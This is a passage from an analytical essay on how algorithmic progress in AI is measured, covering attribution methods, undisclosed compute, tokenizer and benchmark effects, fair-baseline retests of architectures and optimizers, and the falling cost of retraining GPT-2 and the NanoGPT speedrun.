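One can attribute 89% of the improvement to compute by counting the algorithm first, or 56% to the algorithm by counting compute first, without making an arithmetical mistake in either case.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a joint profit among partners. The method averages each cause's contribution over every possible order, which means two orders for two causes, six for three and 24 for four. The credits always add up to the total, and they don't depend on anyone's choice of order. But dividing the four joint points equally is a convention, and no further test of this system could show that two of them are due to the algorithm.

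Whether algorithms and compute have a joint effect can depend on the scale of measurement. If the score starts at zero and we take its square root, the separate gains become 1 and 2, and the combined gain becomes 3. The separate gains now add up to the combined gain, so there is no joint effect to divide between the two causes.

Published Shapley values also rely partly on predicted results. The example assumes that someone has measured all four cases: neither change, each change alone, and both together. Ho and colleagues had to use their fitted formula to predict the cases nobody had tried, such as a 2012 network with GPT-3's size and training data. Any error in the formula, including errors from collinearity or differences between laboratories, carries over into the shares.

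The Shapley values also divide up the fall in perplexity, while the 42% quoted earlier for methods is a share of the growth in effective compute. The 42% is therefore consistent with methods getting as little as 5% of the credit in the Shapley calculation.

### Counting the same engineering twice

In the example from Byrnes's essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a company's utilization falls from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips, and its engineers then restore utilization to 60%. Invented cluster sizes show where the error arises.

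| | Chips | Utilization | Useful output (chips × utilization) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| After the purchase | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| After the engineers' work | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 |

If a company's useful output doubles, the company could attribute a factor of 1.33 to new chips and 1.5 to its engineers, which multiply to 2. An outsider who sees 60% utilization at both the start and the end could attribute the whole doubling to compute and none of it to software. Multiplying the outsider's 2 for compute by the company's 1.5 for engineering gives 3, which counts the engineering gain twice and always overstates progress. Repeated every year for six years, this mistake would add an 11-fold gain that never happened.

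New chips can cause the same confusion. Some can calculate faster with less precise numbers, but engineers have to adapt the training method so that the lower precision does little harm. If this makes training 1.3 times cheaper, a company may attribute to a better algorithm the same gain that someone tracking chip performance has already counted as better hardware.

Byrnes argues that engineering of this kind can't support decades of exponential growth, because utilization can't exceed 100% and a number can't take up less than one bit. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on his essay, lists utilization figures of 30% for Nvidia's Megatron-LM in 2019 (on one chip), 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025, and its highest figure is 55%. These numbers are second-hand, and the commenter says a language model wrote most of the comment.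 If the figures are roughly right, engineers have worked hard to keep utilization about level as clusters have grown.

The size of the error in published estimates is harder to establish. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach (2026) used language models to estimate the number of operations in each winning entry to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Savings in operations explained nearly all of the speedup, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

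That result doesn't rule out the same problem in estimates for large companies, though. The contest began with software that was already highly optimized, and eight chips have few of the coordination problems of a cluster with thousands. Better engineering may also make a larger training run possible without making a small one much cheaper.

One way to avoid double counting is to measure hardware time instead of operations. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* converts time on different chips into a common unit based on their peak speeds. An hour on Nvidia's H100 counts as 3.2 hours on its A100 or 7.9 on its V100. If the same result takes fewer of these standard hours, the saving includes both better algorithms and higher utilization. This method counts each gain once, but it can't show how much came from each source.

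### Training compute that nobody disclosed

Estimates of progress also need the training compute of each model, which developers often don't publish. Even GPT-2's is uncertain, because its developers released the size of the model and its dataset but not the number of epochs, or passes through the data. According to an entry in Epoch AI's database that Gundlach quotes, one paper gives 20 or 100 epochs, and another gives 12 after contact with GPT-2's developers. Each epoch took about 10²⁰ FLOP, so the total could be from about 1.2 × 10²¹ to 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

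Gundlach uses 10 epochs, a figure Karpathy also quotes. He rejects 20 because it would imply that training efficiency, excluding savings in operations and cheaper hardware, got worse between 2019 and 2024. This may be sensible, but he is using a belief about progress to choose an input to his measurement of progress.

Overestimating an old model's training compute makes algorithmic progress look too fast, and so does underestimating a new model's. Underestimates are probably common for recent models, because public figures often leave out post-training and the compute that larger models used to generate training text. Ho, Denain and colleagues removed the models they knew were distilled, but developers often keep distillation secret. The researchers think even OpenAI's o3, a leading model when it came out, might have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

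Such errors matter most over short periods. If someone overestimates an old model's compute by a factor of two, the estimated yearly rate of progress will be twice the true rate when the comparison covers one year, but only 8% too high when it covers nine. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

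### A new tokenizer can change the score

Perplexity depends on how a tokenizer divides the text. Suppose a model's prediction errors over a 100-word passage add up to 500. If each word is one token, the average loss is 5.0 and the perplexity is about 148. If another tokenizer cuts the same passage into 130 tokens and the total error stays at 500, the average loss falls to 3.85 and the perplexity to about 47, even though the model is no better at predicting the passage. Researchers can avoid this problem by dividing the total error by the number of words or characters, which don't depend on the tokenizer.

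A new tokenizer can also change how well a model learns. Ho and colleagues cite a finding that switching from whole words to pieces of words cut an LSTM's perplexity by about 30%. They estimate that a year of progress cuts perplexity by about 10%, so this one change would look like more than three years of progress. They think the switch may exaggerate progress around the time of the first GPT models.

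Other details of testing could also affect measured progress. Removing odd formatting from the Wikipedia text improved perplexity by about 10% in one case. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model cut its perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59. Testing can also hide some progress, because researchers often save computation by giving larger models less preceding text for some predictions, which can raise perplexity by about 10%.

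Ho and colleagues added vocabulary size to their formula to see whether tokenizers explained much of the trend. The halving time was 8.0 months, close to the original 8.4. Most models tested on the same text collection had vocabularies of similar size, so tokenizers probably don't explain much of the overall result. They could still badly distort a comparison between two particular models.

### Joining short-lived benchmarks

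Benchmarks avoid the tokenizer problem, but within a year or two models score close to the maximum on many of them. Researchers then have few models to compare on each benchmark, so any error in estimating a model's compute matters more.

Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to build a longer series by joining 38 benchmarks. They assume that each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D:

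score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 1, and α is a constant for each benchmark that determines how quickly scores rise. When C equals D, the score is 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model two units above it scores 98%. The first unit adds 38 points and the second adds 10, but the formula counts them as equal gains in capability.

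Researchers can compare models that never took the same test by using other models that took both an old test and a new one. If those models score 90% on the old test and 20% on the new one, researchers can estimate how much harder the new test is. The dataset has 1,324 scores from 179 models.

This method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, but some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. The difficulty of new benchmarks is also uncertain because few models have done well on them, and the estimates are probably too high. A longer series gives researchers more models to compare, but later models usually had both better methods and more compute, so the two effects are still hard to separate.

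### What different research designs can show

No single design deals with all of these problems.

| Design | What it can identify | What it cannot identify |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on published models | The overall trend among real models | Separate causes, when methods and compute improve together |
| Comparing sizes within a model family | The effect of more compute on one training recipe | The effect of compute on other recipes |
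| Ablation | The effect of one part, in one system at one scale | Its effect in other systems or at larger scales |
| Retraining old and new methods at several scales | How the gain changes with compute | Gains far above the tested range, or from secret methods |
| Disclosing training compute | The amount of compute behind each result | Why one model did better than another |

Ablation deals with collinearity because the experimenter changes one part and holds the rest fixed. It also removes Whitfill's selection bias, since the experimenter decides how much compute each version gets. But it measures a part's contribution in only one of the possible orders of counting. In the nine-point example, an ablation of the finished system would show that removing the better algorithm lowers the score by 5 points, although adding it to the original system raises the score by only 1.

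The result of an ablation can also depend on the size of the model. In Sanderson and colleagues' tests on small models, techniques that they expected to help large models made performance worse, so a laboratory that relied on those tests might have discarded the techniques. Conversely, Gundlach reports that the founder of the NanoGPT contest does not expect some of the winning tricks to work on larger models, so the contest may overstate how much those tricks save elsewhere.

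Retraining old and new methods at several scales comes closest to measuring the missing cases. Training two methods at two budgets gives all four results in the nine-point example, so researchers can see the joint effect instead of inferring it from a formula. Testing more budgets shows whether the gain keeps growing. The comparison still needs a well-tuned old method, and it gets expensive at the scales that matter most. Anson Ho says that Gundlach and colleagues worked with small models largely because they had little compute.

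Disclosing training compute would cost much less than retraining models. It would correct errors like those in the figures for GPT-2, and if it covered several sizes of each model, it would allow more comparisons within model families. The figures would need to include the compute used for post-training, for failed attempts that developers built on, and for any larger models that produced training data. But in the invented example at the start of this section, we knew every model's compute exactly and still couldn't separate its effect from that of better methods.

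Whitfill suggests another way to use data from real companies, which is to find an event that changed how much compute they had without affecting the quality of their methods. Economists call this an instrument, and good ones are hard to find. Export controls on chips may not qualify, because a company with fewer chips may respond by working harder on algorithms, which could change the quality of its methods. Randomly assigning compute or algorithms in an experiment avoids that problem. Ho, who made the estimate, and Whitfill, who criticized it, argue for new experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* because the existing data and assumptions are so shaky.

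## Whether published improvements survive a fair comparison

Papers that propose a new method nearly always report that it beats an older one. The comparison is fair only if the older method had equal data, compute and tuning, and in many comparisons the tuning is unequal. Tuning means searching for good hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Researchers may tune their own method carefully and then copy the older method's score from someone else's paper.

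Since 2017, several groups have rerun comparisons between newer and older methods under more equal conditions. Much of the newer methods' lead usually disappeared, often because the older method scored far higher than in its published results.

### A 20-year-old network takes the record

By 2017, researchers had proposed many replacements for the LSTM, which dates from 1997. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM with two of them: the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by automated search. All three had the same number of parameters, and the same automatic tuner chose their hyperparameters. The tuner ran about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. The perplexities below are for the Penn Treebank.

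| Architecture | Best earlier published result | After equal tuning, with 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 62.4 (54 million) | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first, with a perplexity 1.4 lower than that of NAS. This lead is probably real, because retraining a network from a different random start changed its perplexity by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues consider a gap of 1.0 reliable. The LSTM's lead was wider on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, but the three designs were closely matched on a third dataset. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reports an ordinary LSTM that beat the previous Penn Treebank record by about one point.

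The new architectures added nothing here, but training had improved a lot. In 2014, an LSTM with 24 million parameters had a perplexity of 78.4. The drop from there to 58.3 is 26%, or nearly three years of progress at the 10% a year that Ho and colleagues estimate. Much of this improvement came from changes that also help other architectures. One is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it memorizes less. Without one form of dropout, the best LSTM's perplexity rose by about 6 points.

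Some of the gain also came from the hyperparameter search, which used compute that a count of the final training run leaves out. Results on WikiText-2 give a rough idea of how much. The best earlier LSTM of similar size had a perplexity of 87.7. Hyperparameters tuned on the Penn Treebank lowered this to 76.3, and a new search on WikiText-2 lowered it to 65.9, so about half of the improvement required the new search.

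### Image generators and image search

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. One produces images, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven versions with similar architectures, trying 100 random hyperparameter settings for each version on each of four image collections. They found no evidence that any version consistently beat an early one, the non-saturating GAN. They also found that a worse version could beat a better one if they tried more settings for it.

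In Lucic and colleagues' tests, the choice of GAN version mattered, but the best choice depended on the images. They scored each version by how far the statistics of its images were from those of real images, so lower is better. The Wasserstein GAN, a newer version, had a better average score than the non-saturating GAN on all four image collections. The difference was negligible on handwritten digits (6.7 against 6.8) but large on faces (41.3 against 55.0). A modified Wasserstein GAN did better still on faces (30.0) but much worse on digits (20.3). Lucic and colleagues also warn that the differences might grow with larger networks and harder images.

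Claimed improvements in metric learning held up worse. Metric learning trains a network to place similar pictures close together, which is useful for image search. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, tested 13 loss functions (formulas for the error that training reduces) from 2006 to 2019. They used the same pretrained network throughout, tuned each loss function on data separate from the test set, and averaged the results of ten training runs.

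Many papers had claimed to improve on contrastive loss, a method from 2006, by more than 100%. In a fair test, contrastive loss found a matching bird 68.1% of the time, more often than any other method. The best newer methods did better on cars, with 85.5% to its 81.8%, and on products, with 76.2% to its 73.1%.

Musgrave and colleagues traced the inflated claims to several causes. Papers kept citing low scores for the old methods, some of which apparently came from a 2016 implementation that used only a tiny fraction of the available picture pairs. One widely cited paper started from a stronger pretrained network than its competitors. Most papers also chose their settings using test-set results. This apparent progress was mostly measurement error, unlike the LSTM's, which came from better training.

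### Most changes to the transformer did not help

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) implemented dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase, starting from a model with 223 million parameters. Most did not meaningfully improve the model. Those that did were mostly small changes, ones that made the model larger or slower, or ones first developed in that same codebase.

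A few changes clearly helped. The SwiGLU activation function cut the loss from 1.838 to 1.789 with no increase in operations. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design, reached 1.758 with about 5% more operations per step, although it had five times as many parameters.

Narang and colleagues think a useful change should work without special tuning, so they kept hyperparameters fixed, apart from using a different optimizer for two of the changes. This is a stricter test than equal tuning, and it probably favours the standard transformer. To check the effect of tuning, they tried 25 other configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. Its loss early in training fell from 2.40 to 2.265, which closed more than half of the gap to the standard model's 2.182. They did not repeat this check for the other designs.

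Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, ran a similar test of newer changes on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The paper's 20 methods include the unmodified baseline, so it tested 19 changes. Only two gave a significant improvement after a correction for testing so many at once. One of those two failed to train at 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, raised the average score on 12 benchmarks by 0.9 points.

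Loss and benchmark scores also diverged in this test. Switching to sigmoid attention made the loss only 2.4% worse than the baseline but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 points.

Zhao and colleagues did not tune each method either, so some of the failures may reflect unsuitable settings. Their baseline already included SwiGLU, one of the changes that passed in 2021. The test therefore measures what later ideas add to an improved transformer, so a poor result for them is not evidence against the earlier gains.

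### A better recipe for the same network

ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, is a common baseline for new architectures. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, kept its architecture and changed only the training. Their recipes distort and blend the training pictures more heavily, and use a different optimizer and loss function. The compute column gives rough estimates based on the number of passes through the pictures and the size of each picture.

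| Recipe | Passes through the pictures | Picture width in training (pixels) | Compute relative to the original | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 224 | 1 | 75.3% |
| New, short | 100 | 160 | 0.6 | 78.1% |
| New, medium | 300 | 224 | 3.3 | 79.8% |
| New, long | 600 | 224 | 6.7 | 80.4% |

The long recipe gets the highest accuracy, but part of its gain comes from extra compute. The short recipe is better evidence of algorithmic progress because it beats the original by 2.8 points with less compute.

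Using the same training recipe for two architectures does not make the comparison fair. Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, an image transformer of about the same size, after finding a good recipe for each.

| Recipe | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| Tuned for DeiT-S | 79.2% | 80.4% |

ResNet-50 and DeiT-S each score higher than the other when both are trained with that model's own recipe. When each model uses the training recipe that suits it better, DeiT-S leads by only 0.5 points, whereas ResNet-50 gained more than 4 points from its new recipe.

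A training recipe that gets a better result from the same compute is algorithmic progress, even if the architecture is years old. Finding that a new architecture added little therefore doesn't prove that there was little progress. For example, Hernandez and Brown gave the later networks a smoother learning-rate schedule than AlexNet. The gain from that schedule belongs in an estimate of total algorithmic progress, but crediting it to the newer architectures exaggerates their contribution.

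A new architecture can also lose its lead in accuracy but remain more efficient. EfficientNet-B2 originally scored 80.1%, 4 points above a standard version of ResNet-50. When trained with the long recipe, both scored 80.4%, but EfficientNet-B2 needed only about a quarter as many operations per image.

### Muon and the other rivals of AdamW

An optimizer is part of the training recipe, so a better one could help many architectures. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, adjusts the size of each parameter's update separately. Muon and several other newer optimizers treat the parameters of a layer as a matrix and adjust them together. Papers have claimed that rivals to AdamW train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Muon* (2025), for instance, reports reaching the same loss as AdamW with 48–52% of the FLOP.

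Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested AdamW and ten other optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned every optimizer thoroughly on the smaller models and extrapolated the best settings to the largest. To reach the same loss, AdamW needed at most 1.4 times as much training text as the best alternative, and only about 1.1 times as much for the largest models.

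Weak baselines explain much of the difference. Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3's recipe, and Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate could make that baseline up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed only because the baseline's learning rate was badly chosen. Comparing models partway through training can also give the wrong ranking, because the order may change as the learning rate falls.

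If the true gain is a factor of 1.4, it is only about half of a claimed doubling on a logarithmic scale. At Ho and colleagues' rate, a gain of 1.4 equals about four months of progress, and a gain of 1.1 about five weeks. The factor of 2 that one of Byrnes's readers credited to Muon therefore looks too high for models of this size.

Later studies disagree about whether the advantage shrinks as models grow. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon and two similar optimizers kept a steady gain of a factor of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain held only when the settings changed with model size by a particular rule, which suggests that poor settings for the larger models could cause some of the shrinkage that other studies found.

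*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again puts a standard version of Muon only about 10% ahead of AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. A new variant, MuonH, is 20–30% ahead, and its lead grows with longer training. MuonH also reached a lower loss than AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the settings for both by hand. Leading models are far larger, and none of these careful comparisons shows how much they would gain.

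The ranking also depends on the training setup. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranks another optimizer, AdEMAMix, first overall. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between studies to differences in batch size, the amount of text processed before each update, because small batches favour optimizers that average out noise.

Muon's extra calculations can also cancel its advantage. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), small models trained with Muon won all 20 comparisons with equal data. But on language, AdamW was ahead when compared by training time, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of that time. The test used a basic version of Muon on a single chip, and Wen and colleagues say good engineering can keep the overhead below 10%. Poorly chosen settings also hurt Muon more.

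An optimizer that achieves lower pretraining loss may not keep its advantage after later training. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) finds that the amount of pretraining data can change which optimizer performs better after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task.

The AlgoPerf benchmark is meant to settle such disputes with common rules. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced it, argues that progress on training algorithms had stalled for lack of a convincing way to compare them. AlgoPerf measures how long each algorithm takes to reach a set result on fixed hardware, over several different tasks. Its competition, described in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), added held-out variants of the tasks, which make it harder to win by tuning for the known ones. According to Wen and colleagues,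 matrix-based optimizers beat AdamW in the competition. The gains from these methods are therefore probably real, even if many papers overstated them.

### Changes that last, and methods that stay secret

The transformer is the clearest case of an architecture that survives retesting. It beat the LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments, and most attempts to improve on it have failed. The size of its advantage is less certain, because poor tuning of the LSTM once made its other rivals look better than they were and may have done the same for the transformer. DeiT-S's lead of half a point over ResNet-50 shows that the transformer's advantage can be small outside language.

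Adoption is another test, since a company that pays for a large training run has good reason to check a method first. Wen and colleagues wrote that AdamW dominated real-world pretraining, and the only notable exception they named was Kimi K2, which used a variant of Muon. *MuonAll* (2025) describes another large Muon run, which trained the Moonlight model on 5.7 trillion tokens. Developers may avoid a new optimizer simply because a failed run is expensive, so slow adoption does not prove that a method is useless.

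Public tests also miss methods that companies keep secret. An academic can publish a new method more easily if it appears to beat existing ones, while a company that finds a way to save a lot of compute has a reason to hide it. The public record may therefore exaggerate the typical published improvement and leave out some of the best methods. Estimates based on the scores and compute of released models can still include a secret method's effect, because the method raises the model's score. But these estimates do not show what the method is, and outsiders cannot retest it against a well-tuned alternative.

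## What it costs today to reproduce an old result

A more direct way to measure the field's progress is to rebuild an old system with today's knowledge and compare its error or cost with the original's. People have done this for a digit recognizer from 1989 and, several times, for GPT-2. They had the advantage of knowing that the result was possible.

### A digit recognizer from 1989

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a workstation. In 2022, Andrej Karpathy trained a close copy on his laptop in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times faster.

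He then asked how much a visitor from 2022 could have improved the network. He kept the training pictures and the time needed to classify a new picture the same, and made these changes one after another:

| Change, added to those above it | Passes through the pictures | Error on test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 4.09% |
| Modern loss function for choosing among classes | 23 | 4.38% |
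| AdamW optimizer | 23 | 3.59% |
| Shifting each picture by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and a simpler activation function | 80 | 1.59% |

Mistakes on the 2,007 test digits fell from 82 to 32, or about 60%. With the modern loss function, the network got every training picture right but did slightly worse on the test digits, because it was memorizing the training pictures. Most of the improvement came from the last two changes, which make memorizing harder.

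Karpathy's final recipe takes almost four times as long to train as the old one, or nearly 12 days on the old workstation by his estimate, so the 60% can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain. But he found that extra passes barely helped the old recipe, so LeCun's team could not have got this result just by training for longer.

More data would have helped too. With 50,000 pictures, about seven times as many, and longer training, the old recipe's error fell by 1.35 percentage points to 2.74%, and the modern recipe's fell by 0.34 points to 1.25%. The benefits of more data and better methods partly overlap, since shifting a picture by a pixel also creates a new training picture.

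The 60% is approximate. The 1989 pictures are lost, so Karpathy used shrunken digits from the MNIST collection, and his copy of the old network had a lower error rate than the 5.0% LeCun's team reported. He also watched the test error as he made his changes and reports no separate validation set for choosing among them, which tends to make the final error lower than it would be on new data.

Some famous later inventions were no use to him. A tiny image transformer with about the same number of parameters and operations did worse than the old type of network, and he notes that residual connections matter only in much larger networks. He concluded that in 1989 he would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress. That fits Gundlach and colleagues' argument that the most valuable methods deliver their gains only as computing budgets grow.

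### GPT-2 for less than $100

Karpathy's estimate of $43,000 for training GPT-2 in 2019, which Willison (2026) quotes, is the price of 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week at $8 per chip-hour. Later runs reached a similar or slightly better score on one machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips:

| Date | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (original) | 168 hours | about $43,000 |
| 2024 | about 24 hours | $672 |
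| October 2025 | about 12 hours | about $290 |
| January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| February 2026 | 2.76 hours | about $66 |
| March 2026 | 1.65 hours | about $40 |

The 2024 figure is for Karpathy's first full replication and comes from *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. The rest are for nanochat, his later project. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, gives the 12-hour figure and the machine's rental price of about $24 an hour. The last two costs also use this price. The February time is from nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard*. The March time is less certain because it comes from RepoPilot, an automatic summary of the project's code.

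The $73 run cut the cost 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The March run would bring the reduction to nearly 1,100-fold, or 2.7-fold a year. Part of that further reduction came from nanochat's switch to ClimbMix, a dataset of training text from Nvidia.

The cost fell by an average of about 2.3-fold a year up to the 2024 replication, then ninefold in roughly a year and a half. I would not read much into this apparent acceleration, because the same saving may have been possible before anyone tried it. Karpathy also used different tests, matching GPT-2 in 2024 on HellaSwag, which tests common-sense sentence completion, and in 2026 on CORE, which combines 22 evaluations.

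### Where the 600-fold saving came from

Byrnes offers a breakdown of the saving in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning methods | 5 | 25% |
| Software tuned to the chips | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

This is a guess that Byrnes says he did not check in detail. Only the hardware factor is based on a measured trend, Epoch AI's estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys grows by 30% a year. If the guess is right, learning methods alone improved by about 26% a year, and learning methods and data together improved about 1.7-fold a year.

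Counts of operations give a rough check on Byrnes's factors. Mintlify, a documentation site, lists 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the $73 run. GPT-2 took about 10²¹ FLOP if its developers made 10 passes through their data, and about twice that if they made 20, so the new run needed between 22 and 44 times fewer operations. Byrnes's factors for methods and data multiply to 40, which is possible but near the top of that range. If GPT-2's developers made 10 passes, the reduction was only about 22 times, and each dollar would have to buy about 27 times as many operations as in 2019, well above the 15 that his other two factors imply.

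In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach accounts for the fall in cost only as far as the $672 replication. He starts from $50,000, divides by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer operations, and gets about $1,670. He attributes the remaining factor of about 2.5 to better use of the chips. He credits the threefold saving in operations to better text and to not repeating the same text many times, and does not list learning methods separately.

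The leftover factor of 2.5 matches Byrnes's figure for tuned software, but the match depends on the peak speed Gundlach uses for the H100, 1,979 trillion operations a second. At the 16-bit precision common in training, the chip reaches that speed only on sparse calculations, which skip zeros, and ordinary training can use about half of it. Halving the speed would cut Gundlach's hardware gain to between 5 and 6, close to Byrnes's 6, and roughly double the leftover. Gundlach also warns that his prices and his count of passes could be off by a factor of four.

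### Racing to a loss of 3.28

In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model fastest to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text, a perplexity of about 27. Karpathy's 2024 copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached that level in 45 minutes. Speedrun times do not depend on the price of chips, because the hardware is fixed at eight H100s, whereas the costs of retraining GPT-2 and those in the DawnBench contest do.

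The rules, which Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* reproduces, forbid changing the training text, though contestants may use less of it. They must also submit enough runs to show that the average loss really is below 3.28, since results vary by chance. Almost anything else goes. These are some of the records:

| Date | Time | What changed in that record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's starting version |
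| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding of word order |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | The Muon optimizer |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | New activation function, extra normalization, different starting values |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | Much longer passages of text, with a faster way of computing attention |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Several changes to attention and a faster version of Muon |
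| June 2026 | 77 seconds | Changes from an automated research project |

The first version trained on 10 billion tokens. By early 2025, the record run needed only 0.73 billion, so most of the saving came from learning more from each token. The record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within the next three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Wang (2026) credits a group called Recursive with lowering the record from 79.7 seconds to the June 2026 time of 77.34 seconds.

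METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from (METR, 2026). Together, these records made training 31 times faster by March 2026. Techniques copied from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, techniques that contestants substantially adapted contributed 3.0, and techniques they invented contributed 1.6. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while about a third of the later records were inventions.

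Many of the useful changes were mundane. Upgrading PyTorch, the software library the contestants use, cut the record from 13.1 minutes to 12.0. An AI system called Station found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR sorted the ideas by depth, with help from a language model, and credits the shallow and moderate ones with about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup.

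### From a 31-fold speedup to 1.6-fold a year

A 31-fold speedup in 22 months works out to about 6.5-fold a year. Gundlach uses nearly the same records but spreads a thirty-fold gain over seven years, which gives 1.6-fold a year. He uses the longer period because the contest began in 2024 with a model much like the GPT-2 of 2019, and its early records mostly applied research published in between. His estimate seems the better one, given how much of the speedup METR traces to borrowed ideas.

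Gundlach's factor of about 1.1 for everything other than savings in operations may be slightly low. The PyTorch upgrade and a switch to less precise numbers in November 2024 together gave a factor of about 1.15, and neither should save many operations. Later changes may have made the chips less busy, or the estimated operation counts may be a little off.

The contest cannot show how much software improvements contributed before 2024. In an analysis cited by METR, Parker Whitfill found a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware since 2019, including savings from lower precision and faster attention software. Counting operations alone, he found a rate of 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, close to Gundlach's.

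Better data raises the rate of improvement. Karpathy's 2024 copy of the smallest GPT-2 matched the original's HellaSwag score with under 10 billion tokens, while Gundlach assumes the original trained on about 100 billion. Multiplying the contest's 30-fold gain by this factor of 10 gives 300-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. For the largest GPT-2, the saving from data was only three- to fourfold.

Gundlach doubts that better text explains all of this. OpenAI made many passes through a small dataset, while the replications mostly used each page once. He guesses that better text, in the same quantity, accounted for a factor of 2 to 4. The rest came from using data better, which OpenAI could have done in 2019 with a larger collection of ordinary web pages. The educational pages in the newer dataset may also be especially helpful for HellaSwag.

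The contest's rate of 1.6-fold a year is close to the 1.58-fold that Gundlach derives from his team's earlier experiments for runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. But the earlier figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch to the transformer, which GPT-2 already used. For 2019 to 2023, the years the two studies share, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the contest's rate implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach suspects that some contest tricks work only on small models, and that his team's experiments missed some real innovations.

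### What survives in a larger model

In October 2024, contestants scaled their then-current recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2. According to Ecosyste.ms, it matched GPT-2's HellaSwag score for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's replication. (The $576 and the $672 given earlier are both consistent with a 24-hour run on eight chips, at $3.00 and $3.50 per chip-hour.) The recipe therefore cut the cost 2.5-fold at this size. On the small model, which is one-twelfth the size, it was about 3.5 times as fast as the starting version, so most of the gain remained at the larger size.

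Later tricks may have carried over less well. Karpathy's 2024 replication used just under 30 billion tokens, or up to 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about six times as much as the $73 nanochat run of January 2026. By then, the contest had achieved close to a 30-fold saving on the small model. Karpathy says that many of nanochat's improvements came from the contest, but according to Mintlify, nanochat's rules require a change to work across a range of model sizes and keep the code clean. The sixfold figure therefore partly reflects what nanochat's developers chose to leave out.

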